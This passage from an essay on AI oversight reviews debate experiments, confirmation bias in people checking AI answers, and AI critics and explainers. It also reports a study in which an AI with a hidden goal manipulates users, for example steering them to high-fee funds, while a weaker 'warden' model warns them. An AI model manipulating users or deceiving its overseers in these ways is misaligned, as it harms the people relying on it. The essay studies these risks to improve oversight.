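The estimates were mostly close, and least accurate for GPQA, the smallest collection. But no specialists took part, because the researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys. The experiments show that the arithmetic works, but they don't show whether real cardiologists can reliably rule out heart disease.

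The arithmetic also works only if each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Yin and colleagues warn that the estimate is biased otherwise, for example if people choose the most plausible wrong option, but they did not test how large the bias is. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time on questions with four options, and 80% of the time it is wrong, it picks the most tempting wrong answer. If specialists always ruled out that answer, p would be 12% and the estimate would be 64%. If they always ruled out an absurd option that accounts for 10% of the AI's mistakes, p would be 1.5% and the estimate would be 95.5%.

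Overestimating the AI is more dangerous than underestimating it. If specialists chose which options to check, the result would probably be an overestimate, because absurd options are the easiest to rule out. Drawing the options at random prevents this, provided that every option has a specialist and nobody skips the hard cases. Specialists also inflate the estimate when they rule out a right option. If 2% of the options they ruled out were right, correcting for this would lower the estimate for this AI from 85% to about 80%.

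A hospital board could run the draw and do the arithmetic itself. It would still depend on specialists, but much less on each one. The board would learn how often the AI is right, but a doctor who has to act on one diagnosis still wouldn't know whether that diagnosis is right.

### Letting two AI systems argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems in 2018, partly by analogy with interactive proofs. The hope is that a false argument has a weak step, and that the opponent can find it and make it simple enough for a less able judge to assess. But debaters use ordinary language, and no known theorem guarantees that a dishonest debater will lose in front of a human judge.

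Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues held debates about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. When weaker AI models judged, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In many of these experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that people normally face a different problem, since an AI usually gives the answer it favours and is often right. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose which answer to argue for, again with weak AI models as judges. Debate had no consistent overall advantage over consultancy,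 though the judges did better with debate when the AI had chosen wrongly.

Some more recent results with human judges are positive. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge disputed claims about COVID-19. The participants' judgements were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single AI. But when Recchia and colleagues published their paper, they knew of no public experiment in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with a leading modern AI that simply argued for its preferred answer.

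Stronger debaters may not solve this. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable AI judges reached the right verdict more often, while more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues note that the better judges may have already known more of the answers. A layperson judging a new proof doesn't already know the answer. If both debaters are copies of one model, both may miss a mistake that the model tends to make.

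### Why checking can make people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The AI answered two-choice questions about medicine, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language, and got exactly three-quarters of them right.

The first experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four questions before and after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the AI's answers. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall. It did improve accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong, where oversight matters most, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

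In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a first guess, read the AI's answer and reasoning, and then searched the internet for about 20 minutes without using any other AI. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the AI whose answers they were checking.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% |
| Freelancers who saw its answer | 74% |
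| Freelancers who saw its answer and its research suggestions | 73% |
| Ten people who searched the internet without any AI | 73% |

At 20 minutes a question, the freelancers did about 1,700 hours of research, and they did no better than if they had copied the AI's answers. Scores varied widely among the ten people without AI. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while another two scored 50% and 58%.

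After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the AI's answers than before, even when the answers were wrong. This was still true in the second wave, when each right answer earned a $15 bonus. Their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong, so they learned something, but not enough to correct its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

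An AI's wrong answer can contain many true statements, so confirming one of them is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a right answer makes six true claims and a wrong one makes five true claims and one false one. A reader who starts out 75% sure that the answer is right, then checks one claim at random and finds it true, should become only 78% sure. Someone who confirms several easy claims and stops may feel much surer than that without having checked the claim that decides the question.

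The AI in these experiments is now old, and the researchers tested only simple methods on questions with two possible answers. Even so, newer models may make the problem harder. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 study in which people working with an AI did better than either the AI or people alone. On the study's factual questions, participants may have succeeded mainly by answering what they already knew and leaving the rest to the AI. This strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

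Having judges commit to their own view before they see the AI's answer is a sensible precaution, but it can't be enough, because the freelancers did that too. Keeping the AI's answer from judges until the end may work better, but that is hard when the output is a company's widely reported theorem.

### An AI that warns you about another AI

People also need protection from an AI that tries to mislead them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI, called a warden, that follows a conversation and privately warns the user when it detects possible manipulation. The warden can't block anything, so the user still decides what to do.

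Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help. They chose between two job candidates, decided which of their files a coding agent could see, chose a business strategy to present to a board, and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a fund with high fees. Half of the participants also had a warden, a weaker model than the AI that was manipulating them.

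The manipulator succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The improvement was largest for the investment (45 percentage points) and smallest for the hiring decision (19 points, not statistically significant).

The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for example, the warden sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as manipulation.

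If falling for manipulation and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of AI agents are manipulative, since 35 × 0.20 is roughly 8.6 × 0.80. If falling for manipulation is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 2.4%.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with AI models in place of the users. A warden no more capable than the simulated user it protected cut the manipulator's success from 34.7% to 13.5%. One as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. This suggests that a weaker model can usefully monitor a stronger one. But the simulations predicted people's decisions poorly, and false alarms did more harm in them, at 14.8 percentage points.

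A warden mostly helps people use information they already have. The participants could read the candidates' profiles and the funds' odds for themselves. Someone reading about a 300-page proof can't check the mathematics that way, and a warden that detects pushy language may miss an honest mistake stated calmly.

### AI critics and the 940-page draft

AI models used as critics can quickly look for mistakes in the work itself. Readers using AI models reported problems in Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis within hours of its release on 20 November 2026. Ravi Vakil, who posted the draft, and Brian Conrad, Masullo's doctoral adviser, had planned to announce the proof once enough experts had checked it, but they changed their plans because Levent Alpöge announced his proof with Claude that day, according to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？*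 (2026).

The mathematician John Baez collected the readers' reports on his blog. The readers said that a key calculation might be wrong and that one conclusion did not follow from the steps before it. The part that should have produced the final result contained only placeholder text, and the central theorem had neither a statement nor a proof. Conrad said that the manuscript was undergoing major revision.

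The episode is weaker evidence for AI critics than it seems. Masullo had spent about 12 years on the work and said he already knew the draft contained many errors. A reader can also notice that the end of a proof is missing without using AI or knowing number theory. Still, anyone reading unaided would have struggled to find specific problems in 940 pages within hours.

A critic's report is often much easier to check than the work it criticises. An expert may need only an afternoon to decide whether one calculation is wrong, while nobody can check 940 pages in that time. Experts can also divide the reading. For example, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon who has worked extensively on the material in the last appendix, thought its hundred or so pages could be much shorter, because a lot of the material was standard for category theorists and topologists, if not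 for number theorists. That opinion was about length, not correctness, but a number theorist could use it to avoid treating those pages as new.

A report of no faults is much weaker evidence, because a critic can miss them. Sinha and colleagues found in 2025 that language models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve. Critics also raise false alarms, as GPT-5.2 often did when it compared formal statements with their originals. An outsider can ask an AI to list the faults in any proof, but usually needs a specialist to tell which ones matter.

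Software projects show what happens when many outsiders do this at once. In *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault*, Haas (2026) reports that a huge number of people now use AI to find bugs in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. From early April to late September, developers made 1,169 changes to the version they were preparing for release, up from 724 in the same period of 2025. Haas attributes the rise mainly to bugs that AI found. The release normally comes out by mid-October, but it slipped to November or later because finding bugs had become much easier and fixing them only somewhat easier.

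Outsiders therefore found real faults in specialists' work, but the same few specialists had to confirm and repair them. Specialists can also lose time on submissions from people who don't understand what they are submitting. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reports that curl, the data-transfer program he leads, was receiving about ten new vulnerability reports a day. Some people who proposed changes to the code attached long AI-written explanations, and he suspected they "simply don’t understand the change". He now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time.

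### When an AI explainer becomes another intermediary

The curl contributors were passing on an AI's explanation of an AI's code. Someone who relies on such an explanation still relies on an intermediary, which is now the AI. An AI explainer makes a human intermediary unnecessary only if it gives people something they can test themselves.

| What the AI tells an outsider | What the outsider can do | Does the outsider still need an intermediary? |
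|---|---|---|
| This formula fails when x is 0 | Put in 0 and calculate | No |
| This program deletes files | Run it on a spare computer | No, if the files disappear |
| This line of the proof does not follow | Ask a specialist about that line | Yes, but for much less work |
| This is the main idea of the proof | Believe the AI or ask a specialist | Yes |

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after Alpöge released the Lean code, and expanded it to 265 pages a day later. Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. If Claude misdescribed its own argument, the theorem would still be true, but Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the guide describes the same argument as the code.

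Rubinstein reduces that risk by showing readers where the guide is incomplete. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, stated in classical terms, says that it proves none of them outright, and lists what remains to be written up. A number theorist can therefore compare a single assumption with the Lean code, but a non-specialist has to rely on Rubinstein or another reader like him.

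Using models from three companies may also help, because an explainer from the same model as the author can repeat the author's mistakes. Suppose a coding AI makes a serious mistake in one program in ten, and half of these mistakes come from a misconception built into its model. If an unrelated AI explains the programs to a company board and catches 80% of both kinds of mistake, about 2% of the programs it describes as sound are faulty. If the coding AI's own model explains them instead, and catches 80% of the ordinary mistakes but none from the misconception, that share rises to about 6%. Asking that model ten times would catch nearly all the ordinary mistakes, but about 5% of the programs described as sound would still be faulty.

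The gap may be smaller in practice, because different companies' models can also make the same mistakes. It would be larger if the first AI were deceiving people on purpose and a copy of it shared that aim.

A regulator who asks a company's own model to explain the company's code is therefore in the worst position to find a shared mistake, and the company can also change how the model explains the code. The regulator could instead ask another developer's model for inputs that make the code fail. Staff can then run the code on those inputs and see what happens. If the model finds none, the regulator knows only that one search failed, and still needs a specialist to say how much that search would have caught.
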